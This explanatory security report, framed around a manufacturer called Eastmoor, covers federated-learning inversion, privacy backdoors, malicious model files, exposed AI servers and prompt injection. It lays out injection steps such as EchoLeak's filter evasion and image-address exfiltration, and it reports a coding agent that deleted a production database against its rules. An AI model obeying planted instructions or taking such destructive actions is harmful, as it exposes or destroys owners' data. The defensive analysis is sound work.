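Early gradient inversion attacks reconstructed recognisable photographs. In *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025) tested whether an honest-but-curious server could do this with models trained as they are in practice. Most of the team works at Scaleout Systems, which develops federated-learning software, so they have an interest in the result. However, their main tests favoured the attacker, because the server received the gradient of a single image and knew its label.

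The server can also improve the attack on networks with batch normalisation, which rescales signals inside the network using the average and spread of the current batch. For each of these two figures, clients share a running average made up of 90% of the server's previous value and 10% of the client's own. The server can therefore recover the client's exact figure by multiplying the new running average by ten and subtracting nine times the old one, which helps it to steer its search.

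The attack failed on all three object detectors tested when they were trained normally, recovering only noise or vague colour. It recovered faint structure from YOLOv8-nano, but only when the client froze the normalisation during training, which people don't do with that model. Of five modern image classifiers tested at full resolution, only Swin-T leaked recognisable structure, and with a second image in the batch, its reconstruction was almost entirely noise.

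An attack might fail because its search is poor, even if the model is vulnerable, so Valadi and colleagues built a test to check for this. The test moves in small steps from random noise to the true image and compares each step with ten random steps of the same length to see which reduces the mismatch most. For the detectors in normal training, a random step did better 88% to 97% of the time, which means the search had almost nothing to guide it toward the true image. The test couldn't separate vulnerable from resistant models at full ImageNet resolution, so the only evidence of resistance there is that the attacks failed.

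Researchers conclude that reconstruction is improbable for modern image models in realistic configurations. They do not claim that this holds for every factory model, and it would be a mistake to assume that it does.

The experiments covered only images, with one target image per setting, and did not establish whether the result also holds for tables of readings. They also excluded malicious servers and attackers with learned priors (models trained beforehand on similar data). Small, low-resolution networks, which a production-line camera may well run, resemble the ones that did leak.

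Carletti and colleagues trained an image-cleaning model on pictures similar to the victim's and used it to sharpen the noisy output of existing attacks. This learned prior raised similarity to the originals by up to 46%, on a measure designed to match human judgement. In one example, the attack started from an update computed over 256 images with VGG-16, an older network. The attacker needs suitable pictures, which anyone attacking the lighter manufacturer's inspection model could get by buying the lighters and photographing them.

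### What a malicious server can recover from tables

An attacker who reconstructs sensor readings has trouble telling whether they are accurate. A nonsensical photograph is easy to spot, but nobody can tell by looking that 67.2 °C, 2.86 bar and 1,312 rpm is a blend of two records. *No More Guessing* (Diana, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows how a malicious server can overcome this problem.

Their server sets the first layer so that every unit computes the same combination of inputs and only the thresholds differ. A ReLU, a common type of unit, outputs zero when a record falls below its threshold, and that record adds nothing to the unit's gradient. Suppose the combination is just motor speed, and that unit A responds above 1,000 rpm and unit B above 1,300 rpm. Both of the records described earlier activate unit A, but only the faster one activates unit B.

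| | Temperature | Pressure | Speed | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient of A | 3.36 | 0.143 | 65.6 | 0.05 |
| Gradient of B | 1.44 | 0.062 | 29.6 | 0.02 |
| A minus B | 1.92 | 0.081 | 36 | 0.03 |
| Difference ÷ 0.03 | 64 °C | 2.7 bar | 1,200 rpm | |

The subtraction isolates the slower record because the server also sets the later layers so that each unit affects the output by a known, constant amount.

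The server still has to check that only one record lies between two thresholds. In the next round, it divides that band with more thresholds and randomly changes the last layer's weights. If each new band holds at most one record, the old difference is an exact combination of the new differences. If two records still share a band, they mix in new proportions, and the new differences can't be combined to give the old one exactly, except by coincidence.

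Diana and colleagues tried this on a client with 2,048 census records on income. The server recovered every record within 11 rounds and could confirm at round 12 that it had them all. It also recovered the exact value the model was learning to predict, which for a model that forecasts equipment failures might be the number of days before a breakdown. The group's earlier method needed 20 rounds under favourable assumptions. After four rounds, that method had produced nearly 1,000 true records and about 430 false ones, with no way to tell them apart.

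The attack applies only to fully connected networks. The clients accepted whatever parameters they received, and in the main tests each computed one gradient over its whole dataset. None of the data came from machinery, although one dataset held readings from smartphone motion sensors.

These findings are compatible with those of Valadi and colleagues because the studies differ in their data, their networks and how the server behaves. Eastmoor's forecaster takes columns of numbers, and its supplier would control the server. If its network is fully connected, the attack by Diana and colleagues is more relevant.

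### The Swedish hospital pilot

In autumn 2022, before either study appeared, the Swedish Authority for Privacy Protection (IMY) had to judge a federated project on tabular data. It advised Region Halland and Sahlgrenska University Hospital, which wanted to train a joint model to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The two care providers tried the set-up without real patient data.

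IMY's *Federerad maskininlärning mellan två vårdgivare* (2023), the final report on the pilot, treats the other hospital as the possible attacker. Each hospital would hold the combined model and its own patient records, and could use them to attempt membership inference or model inversion. The hospitals estimated that an attempt would take specialist knowledge and a couple of weeks' work, and might succeed. IMY therefore concluded that combining the models could disclose patient data. It said that such disclosure requires a legal basis and noted that Swedish law generally keeps patient data secret. The report's English summary calls extraction "possible, albeit cumbersome" and limits the conclusion to this set-up.

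Valadi and colleagues write that the project got no extension as a result. They present the project as a case about gradient inversion, but IMY named only the two attacks on the combined model. IMY also assumes that an invented patient with a predicted risk near 100% probably matches a real one, although model inversion may produce only a typical case.

The hospitals had a more direct way to get at each other's data. If a server averages two sets of parameters equally, either participant can double the average and subtract its own set to get the other's. It then has the same update that an honest-but-curious server would receive. AI Sweden, the national centre for applied AI, followed the pilot with a project called LeakPro, where Valadi and colleagues have published their attack code.

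### Pretrained models that capture fine-tuning data

A company can avoid sharing updates by downloading a pretrained model and fine-tuning it on its own machines, but the supplier may have altered the model first. *Privacy Backdoors* (Feng and Tramèr, 2024) shows how to edit a model so that it stores some of the fine-tuning records in its parameters.

They set up certain units, which they call data traps, so that each responds to very few inputs. When a record triggers a trap, the training step changes the unit's weights by a multiple of the record and its bias by the same multiple. An attacker who knows the original weights *w* and bias *b*, and can read the new values *w*′ and *b*′, recovers the record by the division used earlier:

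*x* = (*w*′ − *w*) / (*b*′ − *b*)

Thousands of later steps could overwrite the stored record, so Feng and Tramèr designed the trap to shut to later inputs in the same step that stores a record. This works only if the model misclassifies the record, so they connect the trap to the output with a very large weight, which makes the prediction close to random. With *C* classes, the trap shuts with probability 1 − 1/*C*, which is 99.9% for a thousand classes but only 50% for a model that sorts machines into "healthy" and "failing".

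The attack plants traps in a model to store records from its training data. In tests on transformers (the design behind most language models), the researchers used fewer traps than classes because a trap that stays open keeps activating and can ruin the model. A two-class fault detector would therefore be a poor target. From classifiers with more classes, the researchers recovered dozens of records, including some nearly word-perfect questions. However, they reported only runs in which the model remained usable, and the alterations reduced its accuracy somewhat. An attacker usually needs the model file to read the traps, but for a small network, fewer than 10,000 queries were enough to recover a stored image.

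Feng and Tramèr tested only classifiers whose owners retrain every parameter. Many companies instead train an adapter, a small set of added parameters. *From Efficiency to Leakage* (Hou and Lou, 2026) extends the idea to adapters in federated learning. In this attack, a malicious server assigns each of a client's samples its own unit and ensures that the unit changes at most once during local training. Hou and Lou tested the attack on several language models, including versions of Llama and Qwen.

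#### Extracting the data by asking for it

In *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) show that a model's provider can extract the queries a company used for fine-tuning just by querying the fine-tuned model. Before release, the provider trains the model to respond to a secret instruction by repeating a query from its training data that begins with a given word. The model still responds to the instruction after the company fine-tunes it, but now repeats the company's queries.

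The researchers tested four open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, each fine-tuned on 5,000 examples. They recovered 76.3% of the queries word for word in the best realistic case, and 94.9% when they knew every opening word in advance. Some of this recovery is due to ordinary memorisation. In one comparison on a 7-billion-parameter model, the instruction recovered 9.1% of queries without the backdoor and 39.6% with it.

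If Eastmoor fine-tuned its assistant on past conversations, the stolen queries would be its technicians' questions, which may name equipment, settings and faults. The attacker would need to send the assistant many requests. Zhang and colleagues drew 2,000 responses for each opening word and tried at least 50 words, for a total of at least 100,000 requests. A limit on requests would slow the attack considerably. The attack also relies on the model being trained to predict the queries as well as the answers, which is a default in several popular tools. Eastmoor could train the model to predict only the answers, although the model might still memorise those.

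*Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (2026) points out that passwords and keys are harder to get this way because no predictable text leads up to them. The attack it describes instead uses hostile code shipped with the model.

An altered model can also make membership inference more effective, as Wen and colleagues showed in *Privacy Backdoors* (2024), which shares its short title with Feng and Tramèr's paper. For language models, the attacker makes the model memorise a target record before release. Fine-tuning on other data makes the model partly forget the record, so if the loss on it stays low, this suggests that the company's data contained it. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments used smaller models and that the effect on larger ones still needs checking.

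### Secure aggregation

Secure aggregation lets the server add up the sites' updates without seeing any single one. In a common design, each pair of sites agrees on a secret random number. One site adds it to its update, and the other subtracts it. Suppose two sites have temperature gradients of 1.44 and 1.92 and agree on the number 5. They send 6.44 and −3.08, which the server adds to get the correct total of 3.36. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (Ren and Zhang, 2026) describes secure aggregation as a practical middle ground, since training entirely on encrypted data requires far more computation and communication.

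The server still gets the sum of the sites' gradients. For an honest-but-curious server, this is like a much larger batch, which makes the search harder. A malicious server may still be able to separate the records, because gradients add up across sites just as they do within a batch. It would then have the readings but not the site each came from. Diana and colleagues left tests against privacy defences to future work, so this possibility is deduced only from the arithmetic.

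The protection also depends on how many sites contribute to each round. If there are only two, each can subtract its own update from the total to get the other's, as in the Swedish case. If forty sites all take part, a server would need help from thirty-nine of them to isolate the last one's update, but it would need fewer if some sites sat out the round. Eastmoor should therefore ask for a guaranteed minimum number of participants per round. Secure aggregation does not stop membership inference against the finished model, and it makes a poisoned update harder to spot because nobody can inspect it separately.

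### Noise

Adding noise to an update makes the result of the division wrong. If a site adds 0.01 to the bias gradient in the first example, the server calculates 48 °C instead of 72 °C. The noise also disturbs training. Ren and Zhang show that, for well-behaved loss functions, the possible gap between the protected model's final loss and the lowest achievable loss grows with the square of the noise level. They propose adding noise only at right angles to the gradient, so that the update keeps a fixed angle to its true direction. On photographs and chest X-rays, this balanced accuracy and resistance to inversion better than existing defences did, although resistance to inversion is a narrower guarantee than differential privacy.

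Combining differential privacy with secure aggregation lets each site add less noise, because the combined noise only has to hide each site's contribution within the total. *A sandbox study proposal for private and distributed health data analysis* (2025) reports a significantly better balance between privacy and usefulness from this combination.

Feng and Tramèr conclude that weak privacy guarantees, with ε above 8, are unsafe when a company doesn't trust the model's provider. Engineers have often accepted such values because they assumed real attacks would fall well short of the mathematical limit on leakage. Feng and Tramèr built a backdoored model that leaked close to that limit, even though the attacker could only query the finished model.

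### Checks on the model before training

Guo and colleagues recommend that each site inspect the model it receives for suspicious changes to its structure or parameters, and they consider attacks by malicious servers easy to detect this way. Diana and colleagues make detection harder by leaving the structure unchanged and choosing realistic-looking weights for the later layers. But their published method gives every unit in the first layer the same weights, which a site would notice if it compared those units. An attacker who knew about this check might find a less obvious arrangement. Inspecting the model can't expose an honest-but-curious server, because such a server doesn't alter the model.

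Checking a downloaded language model is harder. Zhang and colleagues tried to find their own backdoor by giving the model an instruction similar to the secret one. This worked when the secret instruction was an ordinary sentence, but when it was a meaningless string, the model behaved much like a clean one. Further fine-tuning could even make extraction easier. Wen and colleagues recommend that publishers release checksums, short codes computed from a file that change if anyone alters the file. Eastmoor could use one to reject a doctored copy of a well-known model, but not a model that its publisher had altered before computing the checksum.

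## How infected model files and exposed model servers open company data

A tampered model can leak data through its parameters, but it is often simpler for an attacker to put ordinary program code in the model file. The code runs when a company loads the file. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026) points out that people load shared models through a software framework without inspecting them as they would source code.

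Suppose an intruder tampers with the next version of Eastmoor's failure forecaster before the supplier sends it out. The attack then takes four steps:

1. An engineer at Eastmoor downloads the file.
2. The forecasting server loads the file, which runs the intruder's code.
3. The code acts with the permissions of the account that loaded it and can use any password or key that the account can read.
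4. The code copies the plant's data to an outside address, changes them or encrypts them.

How much Eastmoor loses depends largely on the third step. The forecaster only needs to read the historian. If its account can't write there, the code can disclose past readings but can't falsify or delete them. With more permission it can do more. Girnus (2025), in *CVE-2025-23298*, describes a flaw in an Nvidia library through which a malicious model file could run code with root privileges, meaning full control of the machine. (CVE numbers identify entries in a public catalogue of software flaws.)

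### Why loading a file can run code

Some file formats store only a model's parameters, also called weights. Others also store instructions for rebuilding the whole program object around them. Pickle, Python's built-in format, is a sequence of commands that Python carries out in order when it loads the file. As Kellas, Li and colleagues explain in *PickleBall* (2025), these commands can import and call almost any function on the machine. Developers use this to rebuild custom parts of a model, but an attacker can use it to run operating-system commands before the model makes any predictions.

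The table combines their account with that in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025), which compares the formats of five popular frameworks.

| Format | Contents | Can the file run code? |
|---|---|---|
| Pickle, joblib | Commands for rebuilding Python objects | Yes, unless the loader restricts the commands |
| TensorFlow SavedModel | Weights and a graph of operations | Yes, by design |
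| Keras (.keras) | Weights and a text description of the layers | Safe mode, the default, blocks the best-known route |
| ONNX | Weights and a graph limited to a set list of operations | Some operations may be open to abuse, but there are no known real attacks |
| XGBoost JSON | The model's structure and values as data | No |
| Safetensors | Weights and text metadata | No |

Pickle is still in use, although newer models rely on it less. Kellas and colleagues found that 44.9% of popular repositories on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, contained pickle files in March 2025. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined only popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 and found pickle in 9.3% of them. Neither figure covers the files that industrial suppliers send directly to customers. Pickle and joblib are also the traditional formats of scikit-learn,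 a library for the simpler models that engineers often fit to tables of readings.

A safe format protects only the files that use it. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, found a flaw in Uni2TS, Salesforce's library for time-series forecasting. Uni2TS reads weights only from safetensors files, but it also reads a settings file that names a component to build. It passed that name to a tool that would call any function, so an attacker could use the settings file to run code. Salesforce fixed the flaw in July 2025 by accepting only approved names, and Unit 42 had seen no attacks by December.

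Digregorio and colleagues found six previously unknown flaws in model-loading features advertised as secure, including Keras's safe mode. Each flaw let a model file run an attacker's code. A supplier's assurance that a model is "in a safe format" therefore does not show how the library that loads it handles the rest of the download.

### What scanners catch and miss

Most scanners read a pickle file's commands without running them and check the functions it names against a list. A restricted loader applies a similar list while loading the file and stops at anything that isn't allowed. Kellas and colleagues tested both kinds of tool on 84 malicious and 252 harmless files.

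| Tool | Method | Malicious files missed | Harmless files rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Looks for functions on a list of dangerous ones | 9 | 16 |
| ModelTracer | Loads the file and watches what it asks the operating system to do | 40 | 0 |
| PyTorch's restricted loader | Allows only a short list of approved functions | 0 | 95 |
| PickleBall | Allows only functions that the model's own library needs | 0 | 51 |

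ModelScan missed five files because their functions were not on its list, and three because they fetched the harmful part only while running. ModelTracer checks for new programs, network connections and changes to file permissions. It doesn't treat reading or writing files as suspicious, so it could miss code that overwrote a plant's records.

The restricted loader stopped every attack, but it also rejected all 63 YOLO models in the test. YOLO models find objects in images, which is roughly what an inspection camera does. An engineer whose camera model won't load may be tempted to turn the restriction off. Kellas and colleagues found that the developers of one popular language library had turned it off for all its users.

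The loader itself has had flaws. In PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier, one flaw let a file run code despite the restriction (OSV, *CVE-2025-32434*, 2025). Another, fixed in version 2.10.0, could corrupt memory and possibly allow code to run, though GCVE (2026) lists no known exploitation.

False alarms can be far more common than ModelScan's 16 in 252. Qin and colleagues examined 706 pickle files from popular new repositories by hand and found nothing malicious. PickleScan, the scanner that Hugging Face uses, had flagged 177 of them, and Hugging Face had labelled 21 of the 706 "unsafe". It had put a "caution" label on about a third of the files it had scanned that year, and people who see a warning that often will probably stop reading it.

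Some attacks still got past the scanners. Three leading scanners could not read seven test files that hid pickle commands in unusual packaging, although a framework would have loaded them. Qin and colleagues also built two files that first change Python's list of shorthand codes for functions, so that a harmless-looking code calls a dangerous function. ModelScan read both files and passed them as clean.

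Their own scanner, DITTO, follows the commands without running the dangerous ones, then uses a language model to judge the file's purpose from the relevant part of the record. On 959 harmless and 92 malicious files, it missed no attack and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the harmless files. This is a large improvement, but DITTO's developers assembled the benchmark themselves. Because the language model reads text that the attacker wrote, a buyer should ask whether instructions planted in the file can change the verdict.

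### Servers and packages around the model

A model in daily use depends on several other programs. A model server answers queries, a training cluster trains the model across many machines, and an experiment tracker stores the settings and results of each training run, often with the finished model file. An intruder who can write to the tracker may be able to replace the model file the plant loads next. All of these programs use shared software packages, which developers download from public sites such as PyPI, the main one for Python.

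#### Nvidia's Triton server

Triton is a widely used model server that runs models from most major frameworks. In August 2025, Wiz's *Breaking NVIDIA Triton* described how an outsider who could send it queries might take it over without logging in. An oversized request produced an error message containing the name of a private area of memory. Triton also lets users name a memory area for exchanging data quickly, and it didn't check whether that area belonged to them. An outsider who supplied the private name could read and change the server's internal data, and then use that access to take control.

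If Eastmoor ran its anomaly detector on such a server, the intruder could copy the model and see the incoming reactor readings. The intruder could also change "abnormal" to "normal" in the server's replies, which would put a false entry in the batch record.

Wiz, a cloud-security company, reported the flaws to Nvidia on 15 May 2025, and Nvidia fixed them in Triton version 25.07, released on 4 August. That version also fixed two flaws described in Trail of Bits' *Uncovering memory corruption in NVIDIA Triton (as a new hire)* (2025) that could let a remote attacker crash the service. Wiz showed that the flaws it found exposed Triton servers to attack, but it reported no theft.

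#### Exposed Ray clusters

Ray is an open-source framework for running AI work on many machines. Unless the owner has set up a login, anyone who can reach its control page can submit a job, and Ray will run it. Its maintainers say this is safe inside a closed network, where they expect people to use it, but many people put it on the open internet.

*ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) reports a campaign against Ray clusters that may have begun in September 2024. Lumelsky and Elbaz work for Oligo Security, which sells protection against such attacks. They counted more than 230,000 Ray servers reachable from the internet, but that number includes decoys and doesn't show how many servers attackers had broken into.

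The attackers mainly used the machines to mine cryptocurrency. They also stole database credentials from job settings and configuration files, including some that gave full control of a MySQL database behind a working application. On another compromised cluster, Lumelsky and Elbaz found a 240 GB compressed archive of source code, models and datasets. They describe it as exposed, which is weaker evidence of theft than a record of someone copying it.

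No patch removes the underlying behaviour, because the maintainers do not regard it as a flaw. The administrators of the CVE catalogue withdrew NVD's *CVE-2025-34351* (2025), an entry about the missing default login, reasoning that the default fits the vendor's security model. A company that only checks for missing patches could therefore consider an open cluster up to date.

Ray 2.52.0, from November 2025, added a login token, but as of August 2026 owners still had to switch it on themselves, according to *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing* (Saglam, 2026). Saglam writes for Anyscale, which develops Ray. The same version fixed a second flaw that let a malicious web page send commands to a copy of Ray on the visitor's laptop. CISA added that flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on 17 August 2026 and gave US federal agencies three days to fix it.

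#### The LiteLLM package

LiteLLM is a Python package that passes a program's requests to language models from different companies. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two infected versions on PyPI, which were available for about 40 minutes, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). The added code searched for cloud keys, database passwords and other secrets, and sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. Coopersmith (2026), in *litellm pypi packages compromised, infostealer added*, relayed reports that one version did this every time Python started, even if the program didn't use LiteLLM.

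The maintainers believe the attackers got in through Trivy, a security scanner the project ran on its own software, which had been compromised a few days earlier. PyPI quarantined the infected versions. The maintainers replaced their credentials, rebuilt their release process and published a clean version on 30 March. Affected users had to remove the package and replace every secret on the machine.

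Mercor, which supplies training data to AI companies, said it was one of thousands of firms affected by the LiteLLM attack, according to The Record's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack*. Nolan reports in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (2026) that the breach may have exposed company and user data. A criminal group called Lapsus$ claimed to have Mercor's data and posted samples. Mercor would not say whether the claim was connected to the attack or whether anyone had taken data, according to TechInformed's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to compromised LiteLLM packages*. The theft tool and the breach are well established, but the loss of particular datasets was still only a claim in early April.

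Hartman (2026), in *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign*, also lists ransomware operations and a release of data from the medicines manufacturer AstraZeneca among developments in the wider campaign. This does not show that the attackers got in through LiteLLM. But the package could cause such a loss at Eastmoor if the office assistant used an infected version, because the thief could obtain the password to the assistant's document store.

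### Why plants take longer to close these gaps

Office staff can install a new version of Triton or Ray in an afternoon. Eastmoor may have to wait for a planned shutdown and then check that its models still give the same results, so a three-day deadline would be hard to meet. Until then, it can only restrict access to the server.

Equipment with a built-in model is harder still, because the owner may not know what software is inside. PyTorch made restricted loading the default only in version 2.6. A camera or controller with an older version loads pickle files without restriction unless its manufacturer switched the restriction on. Even then, the restriction in those versions has the flaw that OSV records. The owner usually has to rely on the manufacturer to update PyTorch.

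Where a company puts its model server on the network also affects how far an intruder can get. A forecaster that takes readings from the historian and shows results to office staff needs connections to both the plant and office networks. An intruder who takes it over from the office side may gain a route towards the plant that the firewall would otherwise block. Eastmoor can narrow this route by having the historian send readings to the forecaster, so the forecaster never needs a login to the historian.

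The Ray flaw on laptops matters to engineers who analyse plant data on their own machines. Their copy of Ray may accept connections only from the laptop itself, but the attack came through the browser, which runs on the laptop. An attacker could have accessed any historian data exported there.

### Which step each defence breaks

Signing a model file protects the first step, the download. The publisher computes a signature with a secret key, and the customer can use it to check that nobody without the key has changed the file. This would stop an intruder who swapped Eastmoor's forecaster on its way from the supplier, but not one who had taken over the supplier's release process and its signing key.

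The infected LiteLLM package passed the usual integrity checks because the attackers had published it with valid credentials, according to Red Sky Alliance's *LiteLLM PYTHON*. Comparing the package with the public source code would have revealed the extra code, because the attackers uploaded their versions directly to PyPI and never changed the source. LiteLLM's maintainers later made this comparison for their earlier releases, and they now sign their Docker images (ready-to-run copies of the software).

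A simpler precaution, fixing or "pinning" an earlier version number, had already protected many users from the infected version. Users of the official Docker image were also protected because the image pins its packages. But in a plant, pinning can also keep an old flaw in place for years.

Safe formats prevent the second step because loading the file no longer runs code. Eastmoor can ask its supplier for safetensors or ONNX files and delete any pickle copy that comes with them, since publishers often keep both. Converting a pickle file to a safe format requires loading it once, so the supplier should do it, or Eastmoor should do it on a machine with nothing on it to steal. Scanners can also stop an attack at the second step, but they have the gaps already described.

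Component lists, often called software bills of materials, name every package and version in a product. A company that has one can find out within minutes whether it runs an affected version, though the list doesn't itself stop any step of an attack. LiteLLM was often installed as part of another package, so its users may not have known they had it. For sealed equipment, a list from the manufacturer may be the only way to find out whether an affected version is inside. That list should include the version of the framework that loads the model and the format of the model file, which a list of ordinary software could easily omit.

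Isolated loading disrupts the third and fourth steps. The company loads the model in a container or virtual machine with no stored passwords and no outside connection. Malicious code may still run, but it can steal little and has no way to send out what it takes. Code can sometimes escape from containers, and Wiz mentions two earlier flaws in Nvidia's software that allowed this.

The isolation also has to continue after the first test. Kellas and colleagues found two harmless speech models that loaded a further pickle file only when someone used them, and an attacker could delay malicious code in the same way. Eastmoor's forecaster should therefore run permanently in an environment that can only receive readings and return forecasts. Of the four defences, this one depends least on the supplier's honesty or on anyone having seen the attack before. It can't prevent the returned forecasts from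 misrepresenting the readings.

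## How assistants and agents can be turned against the data they reach

Eastmoor can't isolate its office assistant as tightly as its forecaster, because the assistant has to read documents that many people wrote, and staff may also want it to send messages or update work orders. An attacker can exploit this through prompt injection, which requires only some text that the assistant will read, not a flaw in the model file or the server.

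### Instructions and documents in one stream

When a technician asks Eastmoor's assistant about a pump, the software around the model combines Eastmoor's standing instructions (the system prompt), the technician's question and passages from the document store into a single sequence of text. Markers show where each part begins, and developers train models to prioritise the system prompt and to treat retrieved passages as information rather than instructions. This training makes the right behaviour more likely but does not guarantee it. The model computes its output from the whole sequence, so a sentence in a retrieved passage can influence the output just as the technician's question does.

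Programmers solved a similar problem in databases by sending commands and data separately, so that the database never runs the data as a command, but language models have no equivalent. The survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) describes the blurred boundary between data and instructions as the essence of prompt injection. The Hacker News' *Researchers Reveal Reprompt Attack Allowing Single-Click Data Exfiltration From Microsoft Copilot* (2026) traces an attack on the consumer version of Copilot to the same cause.

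Industrial documents make the problem worse because they are full of genuine instructions, such as "close the isolation valve" or "send the completed form to the supplier". The assistant has to pass these on to technicians without carrying them out itself.

### A maintenance report at Eastmoor

Suppose Eastmoor lets the assistant send email so that technicians can order parts through it. An attacker breaks into a maintenance contractor's email account and adds a paragraph to a pump service report, in print too small for people to notice.

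1. The contractor's report arrives as usual. Eastmoor's software splits it into passages and adds them to the document store.
2. Weeks later, a technician asks the assistant why that pump is vibrating. The software retrieves the passages closest in meaning to the question, including the attacker's paragraph, which mentions the same pump and fault.
3. The model receives the paragraph together with the question and some internal documents about the process. According to the paragraph, a complete answer requires sending the process settings to a "service desk" address.
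4. The model produces a request to send an email, and the software sends it from the assistant's own account.
5. The technician gets a correct answer about the vibration and has no reason to suspect anything.

The attacker never logged in to Eastmoor's network, and every program worked as its developers intended. The planted text could also have come from a supplier's data sheet or a customer's complaint. It can even be planted in a log, since some systems record whatever username an outsider types at a failed login. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) examines log-based attacks on assistants that read logs for security staff, and reports that production-class models now resist most of the cruder, direct forms of injection.

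### What the attacker needs for disclosure and for destruction

Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about these attacks, identifies three conditions for disclosure: the system can access private data, it is exposed to untrusted text, and it can send data out. At Eastmoor, the document store meets the first condition, the contractor's report the second, and the email tool the third. If Eastmoor removes any one of these conditions, the attack can't deliver data to an outsider.

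The third condition is the easiest to overlook. An assistant with no email tool may still display images from the web. To display one, the browser sends a request to the image's address, and that address can contain stolen text.

An attacker can destroy data just by getting text to an agent that has permission to write or delete, without reading anything secret or receiving anything back. An agent with that permission can therefore wipe a database even if it has no internet access. A read-only assistant with internet access can leak a recipe but can't erase it. Corrupting data also requires write permission, unless staff copy an assistant's false answer into a record.

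### EchoLeak: disclosure through one email

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions from their email, files and chats. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) describes how researchers at Aim Labs found that an outsider could extract that data by emailing an employee. The employee only had to use Copilot normally afterwards, and didn't need to open the email or click on anything.

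The email had to get past a filter that Microsoft had trained to recognise prompt injection. The researchers worded the instructions as if for the human recipient and never mentioned an AI, and the filter did not block the email. They also divided the email into sections on many workplace topics, so that Copilot was likely to retrieve one of them whatever the employee asked about.

Once Copilot retrieved the email, the instructions in it led the model to put the most sensitive information in its context into the address of an image. Copilot normally removes external links, but it missed a less common way of writing them. The browser would load images only from approved addresses, but one of these belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that fetched pages from other sites on request, so the service passed the data to the attacker's server. The attacker could also make Copilot omit the email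 from its cited sources.

All three of Willison's conditions were present, and the attack could have leaked anything Copilot had retrieved for the conversation. In a company like Eastmoor, that could include process data an engineer had exported to a shared folder.

Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025 and Microsoft finished the patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot 'zero-click' vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* gives its severity as 9.3 and reports that, according to Microsoft, nobody had exploited it. The academic case study *EchoLeak* (2025) also reports that Microsoft patched the flaw before it became public. EchoLeak is therefore good evidence that the attack worked on a widely used product, but there is no known case of anyone using it to steal data. Ravia's company also sells protection against such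 attacks, so it has an interest in showing that existing defences fail.

Fixing one flaw has not stopped data from leaking through others. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) records another flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, published in June 2026, that let an outsider obtain information. ChatGPT can connect to a user's email and files, and after one attack OpenAI stopped it from adding data to web addresses. A researcher at the security company Radware then got data out using only ready-made addresses, and OpenAI fixed that flaw in December 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data*.

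### Amazon Q: an attempt at destruction

Amazon Q Developer is a coding assistant that can run commands on a programmer's computer. In July 2025, an attacker inserted a destructive prompt into version 1.84.0 of its extension for the code editor Visual Studio Code.

AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) explains how an attacker got code into the version of the extension that customers downloaded. The extension's build configuration contained an access token for GitHub, which hosts the source code, and the token had more permissions than it should have. The attacker used it to add code to the public source, and the release process automatically included that code in the new version.

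The planted prompt gave the assistant the goal of returning the machine to a near-factory state. AWSInsider's *Formatting Flaw Foils Attempted Prompt Injection on Amazon Q* reports that the prompt called for deleting local files and then cloud storage, servers and user accounts. AWS found that the malicious code had reached customers but changed nothing in their systems because a syntax error kept it from running. AWS replaced the credentials, removed the code, released version 1.85.0 and told customers to stop using the old version.

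The supposed attacker told reporters that the code was never going to work and that the aim was to expose poor security. Whether or not that is true, the syntax error stopped the attack before the model could play any part, so the incident gives no evidence of whether the assistant would have followed the prompt.

The route also differs from the one in the Eastmoor example. The attacker tampered with the assistant's own software, much as others later did with LiteLLM, instead of planting a document for the assistant to find. But the harmful part was largely plain English, so a scanner that looks for dangerous functions could easily miss it.

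### PocketOS: the same kind of loss without an attacker

On 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software that car-rental companies use for reservations and customer records. The deletion took nine seconds and involved no attacker. The agent was the code editor Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

Crane, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, is the founder's account of the deletion. The agent was working in a test environment when a login failed. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider, using an access token from an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but it also allowed the holder to delete live data, and Railway's interface carried out the request without asking for confirmation. The backups that PocketOS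 knew about were in the same volume and were deleted too.

The agent was operating under written rules against destructive actions. After the deletion, it produced a "confession" that it had broken them. A model's later account of its behaviour is weak evidence of why it acted, but the deletion shows that the rules didn't stop it.

Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be restricted. Abdelwahab says in Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that narrower tokens existed but that the process of creating one did not make the choice obvious. Either way, PocketOS was storing a token that gave access to everything, though it needed one for only a single small job.

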